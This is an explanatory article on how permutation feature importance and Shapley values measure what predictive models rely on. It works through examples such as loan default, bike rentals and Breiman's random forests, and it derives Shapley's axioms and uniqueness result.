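# Permutation feature importance and Shapley values: what global attributions measure and what they hide about single predictions

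## Models, features, loss and the two kinds of explanation

Feature attribution methods score how much each input of a predictive model matters, either to one prediction or to the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Engineers use these scores to debug models, companies use them to justify models' decisions, and scientists use them to learn which measurements carry information about an outcome.

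Older statistical models needed little explanation. Linear regression, which dates from the early nineteenth century, gives each input a weight that is easy to read. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks offer nothing as readable. Random forests did come with importance scores, which Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count among the milestones of the field. They date the field's boom to about 2015. One of those scores, permutation importance, measures how much worse a model predicts after the values of one input are shuffled. Shapley values, which come from game theory, treat the inputs as players in a cooperative game and divide the result among them. LOCO (leave one covariate out) takes more work because it refits the model without the input, then measures how much worse the model predicts.

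### A model as a function

These methods assume very little about a model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats it as a function $f$ from a list of numbers to a prediction, and the paper's definitions stay the same whether a neural network, a set of decision trees or anything else computes $f$.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which applicants would fail to repay their loans. Each input variable, such as the applicant's age, the number of open bank accounts or the amount requested, is called a feature. A sample is one row of the data, which holds the feature values and outcome of a single past loan. (Statisticians often use "sample" for the whole collection of rows.) Given a new applicant's features, the model returns a probability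 of default.

A loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it for a single case as the difference between the prediction and the true value, though people usually transform that difference. The simplest choice is to square it. Suppose the model gives an applicant a default probability of 0.2. The squared error is $(0 - 0.2)^2 = 0.04$ if she repays (outcome 0) and $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$ if she defaults (outcome 1). The model's average loss is the mean of these values over many loans. Statisticians call the expected loss over the whole population from which the loans come the risk, $\mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))]$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $X$ the features.

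Training a model means searching through some class of functions for one with a low average loss on a set of past samples, the training data. A flexible enough function can achieve a low loss by memorising those samples. For example, a lookup table of old loans would have no loss on those loans but would be useless for the next applicant. So the modeller judges the model on held-out data, which are samples kept out of training.

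The same precaution matters for importance. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that features scoring high on the training data but not on held-out data may lead the model to overfit. The page also warns that a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one, so it makes sense to check how well a model predicts before asking which features it relies on.

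The choice of loss or performance measure can also change which features appear important. The scikit-learn documentation computes permutation importance under three measures for a model of diabetes progression. Under squared error, four features, including sex, score clearly above zero. Under percentage error, only the other three do, and their order is the same. The documentation warns that this agreement is not guaranteed, particularly in classification problems where one outcome is much rarer than the other, as is often the case with loan default.

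### Features that depend on one another

Two features are statistically dependent when knowing the value of one changes what to expect of the other. Most disputes about feature importance arise from such dependence.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are women, and 50 of those women are pregnant. The marginal distribution of pregnancy, which ignores all other features, is 5% pregnant. The conditional distribution given sex is 10% pregnant for women and 0% for men. Shuffling only the pregnancy column gives each patient a value drawn from the marginal distribution, so on average 25 of the 50 patients marked pregnant are men. Hooker and Mentch (2019) use this example in *Please Stop Permuting Features* to point out that the test makes a model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how its learning method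 fills in regions without data. Drawing the new values from the conditional distribution would avoid these impossible patients, but it would also change what the importance score means.

Dependence between a feature and the outcome comes in the same two forms, and neither implies the other. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for each direction. In the first, the outcome is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match. Either coin alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. In the second, one feature equals the outcome and another is a noisy copy of that feature. The copy predicts the outcome well by itself but adds nothing once the original is known.

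A doctor might want to know which biomarkers have any association with a disease, or whether a particular test is still necessary once the results of all the others are known. Ewald and colleagues argue that no single importance score can answer both questions.

### Three meanings of importance

The same paper describes an imaginary data scientist who has 731 days of bike-rental records with 12 features. She trains a random forest that explains 90% of the variance in rentals on held-out days, then computes both permutation importance and LOCO. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since records began appear in the top six of both lists, but in a different order. The order can differ even if she made no mistake, because "importance" has several meanings and the two methods measure different ones.

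Feature importance can refer to what a model uses, what information the data hold about the outcome regardless of the model, or what would change the outcome if somebody intervened. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these by defining when a feature has no importance in each sense. A model does not use a feature if changing only that feature never changes the prediction. A feature holds no further information if the outcome is independent of it given all the other features; a closely related test is whether the lowest achievable loss stays the same without it. A feature is causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

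The first two meanings of "matter" differ when a feature is duplicated, because the model can use a column that adds no information to the data. Suppose a lender's table holds income twice, in identical columns $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the model computes $\frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$. Changing either column alone changes the prediction, so the model uses both. But deleting either column from the data loses no information, because the other is identical.

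Conversely, a feature that the model doesn't use can receive credit. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to records of 25,535 people from a United States health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Shapley values that break the correlations between features gave body mass index a score of zero. Shapley values that respect those correlations gave it some of the credit, because body mass index helps predict the features that the model uses. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of score "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", and recommend choosing by purpose. The first suits an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know about the bank's model. The second suits a biologist looking for genes that influence a drug's effect, since it matters little to her which of several equally good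 models she trained.

How far apart the two meanings lie depends on how good the model is. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call importance for a fitted model extrinsic and importance in the population intrinsic. In both cases they compare the loss without a feature to the loss with it. Let $f$ be the fitted predictor with all features and $f_{-j}$ the fitted predictor without feature $j$, and let a star mark the best possible predictor of each kind. Under squared error the gap between the two scores is exactly

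$$\text{extrinsic} - \text{intrinsic} = \lVert f_{-j} - f^*_{-j} \rVert^2 - \lVert f - f^* \rVert^2,$$

where each term on the right is an average squared distance from the ideal. A poor fit without the feature therefore makes the feature look more important than it is, and a poor fit with all the features makes it look less so. As both fits approach the ideal, the gap closes. In the paper's simulations the two scores agreed best when the learning method suited the process that had generated the data.

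Improving a model's fit does not make its attributions causal. Molnar and colleagues give the example of wet ground, which can help predict tomorrow's weather because it reflects today's, although wetting the ground with a hose would not cause rain. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so that they knew every true effect, and trained a model to predict who would renew. The three features with the highest global scores were the discount offered, advertising spend and the number of bugs the customer had reported.

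The attributions for bug reports, discounts and advertising would all mislead a manager. Customers who reported more bugs renewed more often, but in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one had a negative effect. Customers who needed the product more were more likely to renew, and they also used it more, met more bugs and were more willing to report them. The model could not observe this need. Discounts appeared to reduce renewals because the sales force gave larger ones to customers who were already losing interest, but their true effect was slightly positive. Advertising spend had no effect, and it received its score because it summarised two features that did affect renewal. The model captured the effect of the economy correctly because, in the simulation, the economy varied independently of everything else that affected renewal.

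Conversely, a feature can cause the outcome and still look useless. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which one variable affects the outcome only through a second. If losing a job leads to default only by draining a borrower's savings, a model that already uses savings as a feature gains nothing from employment status, even though keeping the job would have prevented the default. A randomised experiment removes part of the difficulty, because when chance alone assigns a feature's values, an association between that feature and the outcome indicates an effect.

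In their usual forms, permutation importance, Shapley values and LOCO describe either what a model uses or what information the data contain. Permutation importance describes the model, and according to the scikit-learn documentation, it does not reflect a feature's intrinsic predictive value. LOCO measures how much the lowest loss achievable with a chosen class of models rises when the feature is left out. Shapley values can describe either the model or the data, depending on which quantity is divided among the features and how missing features are handled. Causal versions of Shapley values exist, but Sarpong and Commey observe that reading attribution methods in general causally requires assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state these assumptions.

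### Local and global attribution

A local attribution scores each feature's contribution to one prediction, such as an applicant's default probability of 0.2. A global attribution gives each feature one score for a whole dataset. The two can differ, for example when a model uses the number of open bank accounts only if income is low. That feature is locally irrelevant for a wealthy applicant, since no small change to it would change her prediction, but the model still depends on it globally. Local irrelevance therefore doesn't imply global irrelevance, although a feature that the model never uses is irrelevant for every applicant.

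Arithmetic connects the two levels. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, note that most global scores are averages of scores for individual samples,

$$\hat{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of feature $j$ for sample $i$ and $n$ is the number of samples. For permutation importance and LOCO, $s_{ij}$ is the rise in that sample's loss once the feature is gone.

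The earlier applicant, who repaid, had a predicted probability of default of 0.2 and a loss of 0.04. If replacing her income with another person's raises the prediction to 0.5, her loss rises to 0.25, so her score for income is 0.21. A second applicant defaulted after the model gave him a probability of 0.4. If his prediction also becomes 0.5 with another person's income, it moves closer to the actual outcome, and his loss falls from 0.36 to 0.25. His score is −0.11. The average of the two scores is 0.05, a small positive number that doesn't match either applicant's score.

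Shapley-based global scores have the same structure. The most common one averages the absolute values of a feature's Shapley values over many predictions and can be computed without knowing the borrowers' actual outcomes. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, which instead divides up the model's improvement in average loss, and shows that the result equals the average of Shapley values computed on each sample's own loss. One exception to averaging is to train a simple model to imitate the complicated one and read the importance from its coefficients.

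Feature importance can mean three things: the accuracy a model loses when a feature is shuffled, the feature's fair share of a joint result, or what a model refitted without the feature cannot recover. People who use these measures disagree about what should stand in for a missing feature, whether Shapley's axioms make a good measure of importance, whether importance belongs to one model or to the prediction problem, and how much we can learn about a single case from an average over a dataset.

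## Importance as accuracy lost when a feature is shuffled

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the model's loss rises. Much of its appeal is practical. Hooker and Mentch argue against the method but grant that it takes little compute, has no settings to tune, gives stable results because it relies on averages, and is easy to explain to people in applied fields. It works with any loss and, because it needs only predictions, with any model. The score is also in units the user already cares about. If a bank judges its model by the share of loans it misclassifies, the importance of income is the number of percentage points by which that share rises when income is shuffled.

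Shuffling saves the most time over refitting when models are large. Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FORTE*, describe a system that Pinterest runs every day to find features it can delete. Retraining a model without a set of features typically takes days, while shuffling one more feature on 3 million rows takes 41 seconds. In one ranking model, the system found eight features that could be shuffled without worsening any of the model's outputs. Pinterest retrained the model without them, which cut its trainable parameters by 29.9%, and saw no ill effects in a test on live users. The company used shuffling only to screen features and based its final decision on retraining and the live test.

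### Breiman's measure for random forests

Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001). A random forest trains each tree on samples drawn at random, with replacement, from the training set, which leaves out about 37% of the set. The omitted samples, called out-of-bag samples, serve as held-out data for that tree.

After growing each tree, Breiman shuffled one variable's values among that tree's out-of-bag samples and ran the samples down the tree. Each sample's prediction was the class that got the most votes from all the trees that had not trained on it. The variable's importance was the percentage increase in the misclassification rate after shuffling.

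In one of his examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A forest that used only that vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16, so in this case the score identified a feature that was nearly sufficient by itself.

The scores for a diabetes dataset were harder to interpret. Variable 2 scored highest, followed by variables 8 and 6. The error was 29.7% with variable 2 alone and 23.1% with all the variables. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 reduced the error to 29.4%, while adding variable 6, which had a lower score, reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman explained that variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables are identical, a forest picks each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, even though adding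 one to a forest that already has the other would not reduce the error.

According to SAS's software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Adele Cutler retracted the misclassification rate as the loss in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability the forest gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. The margin reflects a drop in confidence even when the predicted class stays the same.

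### The general algorithm

Nothing in the idea depends on trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to any prediction model by shuffling the inputs to the whole model rather than to each tree. The version in scikit-learn works in the same way:

1. Compute the model's average loss on a dataset, $e_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ among the samples, leaving the outcomes and all other features in place.
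3. Run the altered samples through the same model and compute the new average loss, $e_{j,k}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles, $K$ times in all.
5. Average the $K$ losses and subtract the original loss.
6. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

The score is therefore

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_{j,k} - e_{\text{orig}}.$$

A model with 12 features and 10 shuffles per feature needs 121 passes through the data, including the original one, and no training.

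Some programs use a performance measure for which higher is better, such as accuracy. They subtract in the opposite order, so a positive score still means that the model relies on the feature. Arun and colleagues instead report a negative number when shuffling worsens performance, so that their scores have the same sign as the results of their live tests.

### Differences and ratios

Fisher and colleagues divide instead of subtracting. They define the reliance of a model $f$ on a feature as

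$$\text{MR}(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)},$$

where $e_{\text{switch}}$ is the expected loss when the feature's value comes from one random sample and everything else, including the outcome, comes from another. A model reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles.

They chose the ratio so that scores would be comparable across problems. Recording house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies every difference in squared error by a million but doesn't change the ratio. The advantage of the difference is that it keeps the original units. *Model Interpretation*, by Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, uses software that offers both and reports the ratio by default. In its example, a model classifies German loan applicants as good or bad risks, and shuffling checking account status multiplies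 the classification error by about 1.18.

The definition also covers groups of features shuffled together. Fisher and colleagues trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, using records from Broward County, Florida. On held-out defendants, shuffling race and sex together multiplied the model's loss by 1.09. Shuffling age, the number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony multiplied it by 2.78. These numbers apply to this model, and another that predicts about as well may rely on the same features to a different degree.

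### A worked example with four samples

Suppose a dataset has four samples with $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, and the outcome is exactly $2x$. The model also computes $2x$, so its original loss is zero. The shuffle $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ gives these errors:

| Original $x$ | Outcome | Shuffled $x$ | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

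The mean squared error is 4, so the importance of $x$ under this shuffle is 4. Reversing the column to $(4, 3, 2, 1)$ instead gives 20, and a random shuffle can return the values to their original order, which gives 0. Over all 24 possible shuffles, the importance averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 5.8. Analysts repeat the shuffling to reduce this variation, and the average of ten random shuffles has a standard deviation of about 1.8.

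Arun and colleagues point out that a single random shuffle already gives an unbiased estimate of the average over all shuffles, so averaging $K$ repeats only reduces the variance, by a factor of $K$. They also prove that when the performance measure is AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), the variance falls at least as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The proof assumes that the model scores each row independently and that neither class is vanishingly rare.

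They then compared ways of using the same amount of computation at Pinterest. One shuffle of 150,000 rows ranked the features more like a 1.5-million-row reference than ten shuffles of 15,000 rows did. Its rank correlation with the reference was 0.11 to 0.28 higher, depending on the measure and the model output. The reference used only one shuffle, so its ranking was also an estimate, though from a larger sample. They still find three to five repeats useful for smaller datasets.

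Repeated shuffling removes only the randomness of the shuffle. In the four-sample example, averaging all 24 shuffles gives exactly 10, but four other samples from the same population could have given a different number. Error bars that show the spread across shuffles, like those Dandl and colleagues plot, leave out the uncertainty from which samples were drawn.

### Replacing shuffles with pairs

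The average loss over all shuffles can be computed without shuffling. The 24 shuffles of four samples produce 96 individual losses, but only 16 are distinct, because each loss depends only on which sample supplies the outcome and which supplies $x$. Each of these 16 combinations occurs in 6 shuffles. Fisher and colleagues show that, in general, each of the $n^2$ combinations occurs in $(n-1)!$ of the $n!$ shuffles, so averaging over the combinations gives the same result as averaging over the shuffles.

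In four of the 16 combinations a sample supplies its own value of $x$, so nothing has changed. Fisher and colleagues leave these out and average over pairs of distinct samples:

$$\hat{e}_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \neq i} L\big(y_j, f(x_i, z_j)\big),$$

where $z_j$ stands for the other features of sample $j$. In the example the 12 remaining squared errors are 4 (six times), 16 (four times) and 36 (twice). They sum to 160, so the average is 13.3 instead of 10.

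The pair estimate is higher because a random shuffle leaves, on average, one sample with its own value. One sample is a quarter of a dataset of four but a negligible share of a dataset of 10,000. The average score over shuffles is $(n-1)/n$ times the score over distinct pairs. Here, that is $\frac{3}{4} \times 13.3 = 10$. Only the pair estimate is unbiased for $e_{\text{switch}}$, which was defined with two independent samples.

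Statisticians call an average of this kind, over all combinations of distinct samples, a U-statistic. The theory of U-statistics, which dates from the 1940s, implies that under mild conditions the importance estimate is approximately normally distributed in large datasets. It also bounds how far off the estimate is likely to be in small ones.

This estimate requires $n(n-1)$ predictions per feature, or nearly 100 million for 10,000 samples. For larger datasets, Fisher and colleagues offer another unbiased estimate that needs fewer predictions. It splits the dataset in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves. In the example, this pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 and gives 16.

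The ratio fails in this example because the original loss is zero, so the model reliance would be 13.3 divided by zero. A little noise in the outcomes would make the ratio finite but not meaningful. It would be about 1,300 if the original loss were 0.01 and about 13,000 if it were 0.001, although the model would use $x$ in exactly the same way. The difference would be about 13.3 in both cases. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is more stable when the lowest achievable loss is small, and suggest dividing it by the variance of the outcome to make it easier to interpret.

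### The formula for linear models

The value 10 follows from a formula that holds for any linear model fitted by least squares. Let the model be $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, let $r_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ be its error on training sample $i$, and let $x'_{ij}$ be the value that sample $i$ receives in the shuffle. The prediction changes by $\beta_j(x'_{ij} - x_{ij})$, so the new error is $r_i + \beta_j(x_{ij} - x'_{ij})$. The squared error rises by

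$$2 r_i \beta_j (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) + \beta_j^2 (x_{ij} - x'_{ij})^2.$$

The first term averages to zero over the samples and shuffles, because least squares leaves training errors that sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. In the second term, the original and shuffled values behave like two draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice the variance, since each draw contributes its own variance. So the expected importance is

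$$\mathbb{E}[\text{PI}_j] = 2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j).$$

In the four-sample example the coefficient is 2 and the variance of $x$ is 1.25, which gives $2 \times 4 \times 1.25 = 10$.

In this formula, the score depends on the dataset as well as the model, so a feature with a large coefficient can score low if it hardly varies. If a lender's applicants all earned about the same, income would score low even if the model reacted strongly to any difference. Changing a feature's units doesn't affect the score, because the change in variance offsets the change in the coefficient. Hooker and Mentch, whose proof is outlined here, note that the result holds for linear models even when features are correlated. More flexible models can behave differently because shuffling correlated features forces them to extrapolate.

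The factor of two means that shuffling raises the loss more than withholding the feature would. If the model had used the feature's mean, 2.5, for every sample, it would have predicted 5 each time and had a loss of 5. With shuffling, the model uses wrong values in the same way it would use the correct ones, and the loss rises to 10.

The result extends to some nonlinear functions. If the best possible prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of that feature's function, according to *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013). The paper adds that an equally simple expression seems difficult to find without this additive form.

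A more general result uses the total index, a measure from the study of computer simulations. A feature's total index is the variance that remains in the outcome, on average, once all the other features are fixed. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues prove that for a perfect predictor under squared loss, permutation importance is twice the total index if the feature is independent of the others. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) derives the same factor of two when the "features" are an analyst's choices in a data analysis. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, who helped introduce model reliance, also call unrestricted shuffling flawed because of extrapolation.

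### Training data or held-out data

Breiman calculated importance scores on out-of-bag samples, which had not been used to train the tree being scored. With other models, the analyst has to choose between training and held-out data, and the usual choice is held-out data. SLDS LMU's *PFI*, a chapter of a seminar book from the University of Munich, explains that measuring error on the training data makes a model look better than it is.

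A feature's importance can be extremely different on training data and held-out data. Suppose a model memorises each customer's outcome by customer number, and the number has nothing to do with the outcome. On the training data its squared error is zero. Shuffling the numbers makes the model predict somebody else's outcome for each customer, so the error rises to about twice the variance of the outcome and the customer number appears extremely important. For a new customer, the model returns the outcome stored under the nearest number, which is no better than a random customer's. The error is already about twice the variance before shuffling, and shuffling doesn't change it, so the importance on held-out data is about zero.

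Both scores are correct. The training score shows that the model's output depends heavily on the customer number, and the held-out score shows that this dependence doesn't make its predictions for new customers more accurate.

Fisher and colleagues are less strict about held-out data. They prove a limit on the error in estimated reliance that applies to every model in a class at once, as long as the class isn't too flexible, as it would be if it included lookup tables. With enough samples and a sufficiently restricted class, an analyst can use the same data to train a model and to measure how much it relies on a feature.

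### Negative scores

A negative score means the model predicted better after the shuffle. Small negative scores are usually noise. If a feature has no effect on accuracy, its estimated importance will fall below zero by chance about as often as above it, and more samples or repeats will bring the estimate closer to zero.

A large negative score means the model uses the feature in a way that is wrong for the data at hand. Suppose the four outcomes are still $2x$ but the model computes $10 - 2x$, which has the direction backwards. Its loss is 20 before shuffling and averages 10 over all shuffles, so the importance is −10. This can happen when a relationship in the training data has since reversed. Fisher and colleagues observe that such a model is rarely the best available, since the same class often contains a model that ignores the feature and predicts at least as well. Here, a model that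 always predicts 5 would have a loss of 5.

### Why the scores don't add up

Shuffling a feature destroys both its own contribution and its interactions with other features. Each feature's score therefore includes those interactions in full, according to lecture slides from the University of Munich. An interaction between two features is counted twice, once in each feature's score.

The two fair coins from the previous section are the simplest case. The outcome is 1 when they differ, and a model that uses both coins is always right. Shuffling either coin leaves the model right half the time, so each coin has an importance of 50 percentage points. The scores sum to 100 points, although the model is only 50 points more accurate than guessing. Shuffling both coins together also lowers accuracy by 50 points.

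Feature importances can sum to more than the model's improvement over always predicting the mean outcome, even when no features interact. In the four-sample example, predicting the mean would give a loss of 5, so the model's improvement is 5, but its only feature has an importance of 10.

When features duplicate each other, the scores can also add up to less than the features' joint importance. Suppose the dataset contains $x$ twice and the model adds the two columns instead of doubling one. Each column has a coefficient of 1, so shuffling either one raises the loss by 2.5 on average, and the two scores sum to 5. Shuffling both columns together, so that each sample receives a matching pair, raises the loss by 10 as before. An analyst who looked only at the separate scores would underestimate how much the model depends on $x$.

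Arun and colleagues found that the effect of shuffling features together can differ greatly from the sum of their individual effects. They took 189 groups of features from Pinterest's ranking model that could each be shuffled without reducing the model's AUC for users opening an image close up. The individual changes summed to an improvement of 6.6%, but shuffling all the groups together improved the AUC by only 3.1%. For clicks through to an outside page, the individual changes summed to a loss of 10.7%, but shuffling the groups together produced a gain of 2.0%. Pinterest therefore shuffles whole sets of candidate features together before it retrains a model without them.

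### No direction

Permutation importance also doesn't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the prediction. The linear formula squares the coefficient, so $x$ has an importance of 10 both in a model that computes $2x$ and in one that computes $10 - 2x$, if each fits its own outcomes exactly. A lender who learns that income has the highest score still doesn't know whether the model predicts lower risk for higher incomes. To find out, she could make a partial dependence plot by setting every applicant's income to the same value, averaging the predictions, and repeating this across the range of incomes.

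## Importance as a fair share fixed by Shapley's axioms

Permutation importance scores need not add up to what the features achieve together. Business partners who earn more together than apart face a similar problem when they divide the total. Lloyd Shapley solved a general form of this problem in *A value for n-person games* (1953), and machine-learning researchers later applied his solution to the features of a model.

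Game theorists assumed that players could assign a value to every prospect they faced, but for most cooperative games they had no way to value the prospect of playing. To fill this gap, Shapley wanted to find what taking part in a game is worth to each player.

### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

Suppose player 1 can earn 10 alone and player 2 can earn 20, but together they earn 50. Player 3 earns nothing alone and adds nothing to what the others earn. All three work together and have 50 to divide.

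A coalition is any subset $S$ of the set $N$ of all players. The value function $v$ gives the amount that each coalition can earn without the others. The empty coalition earns nothing, and the rest earn

$$v(1)=10,\quad v(2)=20,\quad v(3)=0,\quad v(12)=50,\quad v(13)=10,\quad v(23)=20,\quad v(123)=50.$$

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is how much the coalition's earnings rise when the player joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Player 1 contributes 10 to the empty coalition but 30 to the coalition containing only player 2, because $50 - 20 = 30$.

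The simplest ways of dividing the money pay out too little or too much. If each player gets what they could earn alone, the payments sum to 30 and 20 is left over. If each gets what the group would lose without them, player 1 is owed 30 and player 2 is owed 40, which is 20 more than there is. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, give the extreme case of a project that earns 1 if everybody takes part and nothing otherwise. If any one player left, the group would earn nothing, so under the second rule each player would be owed the whole amount.

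### The four axioms

Shapley didn't propose a formula and then defend it. He listed properties that a division rule should have and worked out which rules have them. Let $\phi_i(v)$ be player $i$'s share in the game $v$. In their usual modern form, the axioms are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together, $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same share. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
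- Null player: a player who never contributes anything gets nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

Shapley's paper has only three axioms because one of them, the carrier axiom, covers both efficiency and null players. Under that axiom, the shares of any group that includes every player who matters must add up to the whole total.

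The efficiency axiom requires only that the players divide all of $v(N)$ among themselves. Working together may still be inefficient in the economic sense because, as Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games*, players might earn more by splitting into separate groups.

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four axioms. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, illustrates a closely related axiom, linearity, with a cricket match. The players face one game if their team wins the toss and another if it loses. Under linearity, a player's share before the toss equals the average of their shares in the two games, weighted by the probability of each.

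The convention that the empty coalition has a value of zero is only a minor restriction. When the players are features, the model usually still has a prediction when no features are known, such as the average prediction. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that subtracting this starting value from the value of every coalition leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. The total divided among the features is then $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

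### The average over joining orders

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Let the players join one at a time in a random order, pay each the marginal contribution they make on arrival, and average over all orders. For the example, the six orders give:

| Order | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
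| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 0 |

In symbols, let $P_i^{\pi}$ be the set of players who come before player $i$ in the order $\pi$. With $n$ players there are $n!$ orders, and the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big].$$

Many orders produce the same marginal contribution, because only the set of earlier arrivals matters. The players in $S$ can arrive before player $i$ in $|S|!$ different orders, and the remaining players can follow in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders. Grouping the orders by coalition gives

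$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

For three players the weights are 2/6 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 2/6 for the other two together. Player 1's share is therefore

$$\tfrac{2}{6}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 30 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{2}{6}\cdot 30 = 20.$$

The grouped form also has fewer terms. With ten players it has 512 per player, compared with 3,628,800 orders.

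This average satisfies the axioms. In any order the contributions add up to $v(N)$, so their averages do too. A null player contributes zero in every order, so its average is zero. If two players are interchangeable, swapping their positions in an order swaps their contributions, so their averages over all orders are equal. A marginal contribution in a combined game is the sum of the marginal contributions in the two separate games, so the averages add as well.

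Averaging over orders can give credit to a player who adds nothing when joining last. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) considers people who each own a single glove, where a matching pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. With one left glove and two right gloves, the group loses nothing if one owner of a right glove leaves, and in a competitive market the price of a right glove would be zero. The Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove 2/3 and each of the others 1/6, since each of them completes the pair in one of the six orders. The same issue arises when a model has exact duplicate features.

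### Why no other rule satisfies the axioms

The proof of uniqueness breaks a game into unanimity games, which are so simple that the axioms allow only one way to divide each game's payoff. In the unanimity game $u_T$, a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of the set $T$, and 0 otherwise.

Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, $v = \sum_T c_T u_T$, and the weights are unique. They can be found by starting with single players and working up to larger coalitions:

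$$c_T = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} c_R.$$

The weight of a coalition $T$ is its earnings minus the weights of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Computing the weights from the smallest coalitions up gives exactly one value for each, so there is only one set of weights.

In the example, $c_1 = 10$, $c_2 = 20$ and $c_3 = 0$. Players 1 and 2 together have $c_{12} = 50 - 10 - 20 = 20$, which is the surplus they earn only by cooperating. The other pairs have weights of zero, and so does the full group, since $50 - 10 - 20 - 20 = 0$. The game is therefore

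$$v = 10\,u_1 + 20\,u_2 + 20\,u_{12}.$$

In a single piece, $c_T u_T$, players outside $T$ contribute nothing, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable because the piece is worth zero until all of them are present, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes these shares add up to $c_T$, so each member must get $c_T/|T|$, even if $c_T$ is negative.

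Additivity then allows only one answer for the whole game, which is the sum of a player's shares in the pieces:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must give these shares. The average over joining orders satisfies them, so it must equal this sum. Player 1 gets $10 + 20/2 = 20$, player 2 gets $20 + 20/2 = 30$ and player 3 gets nothing.

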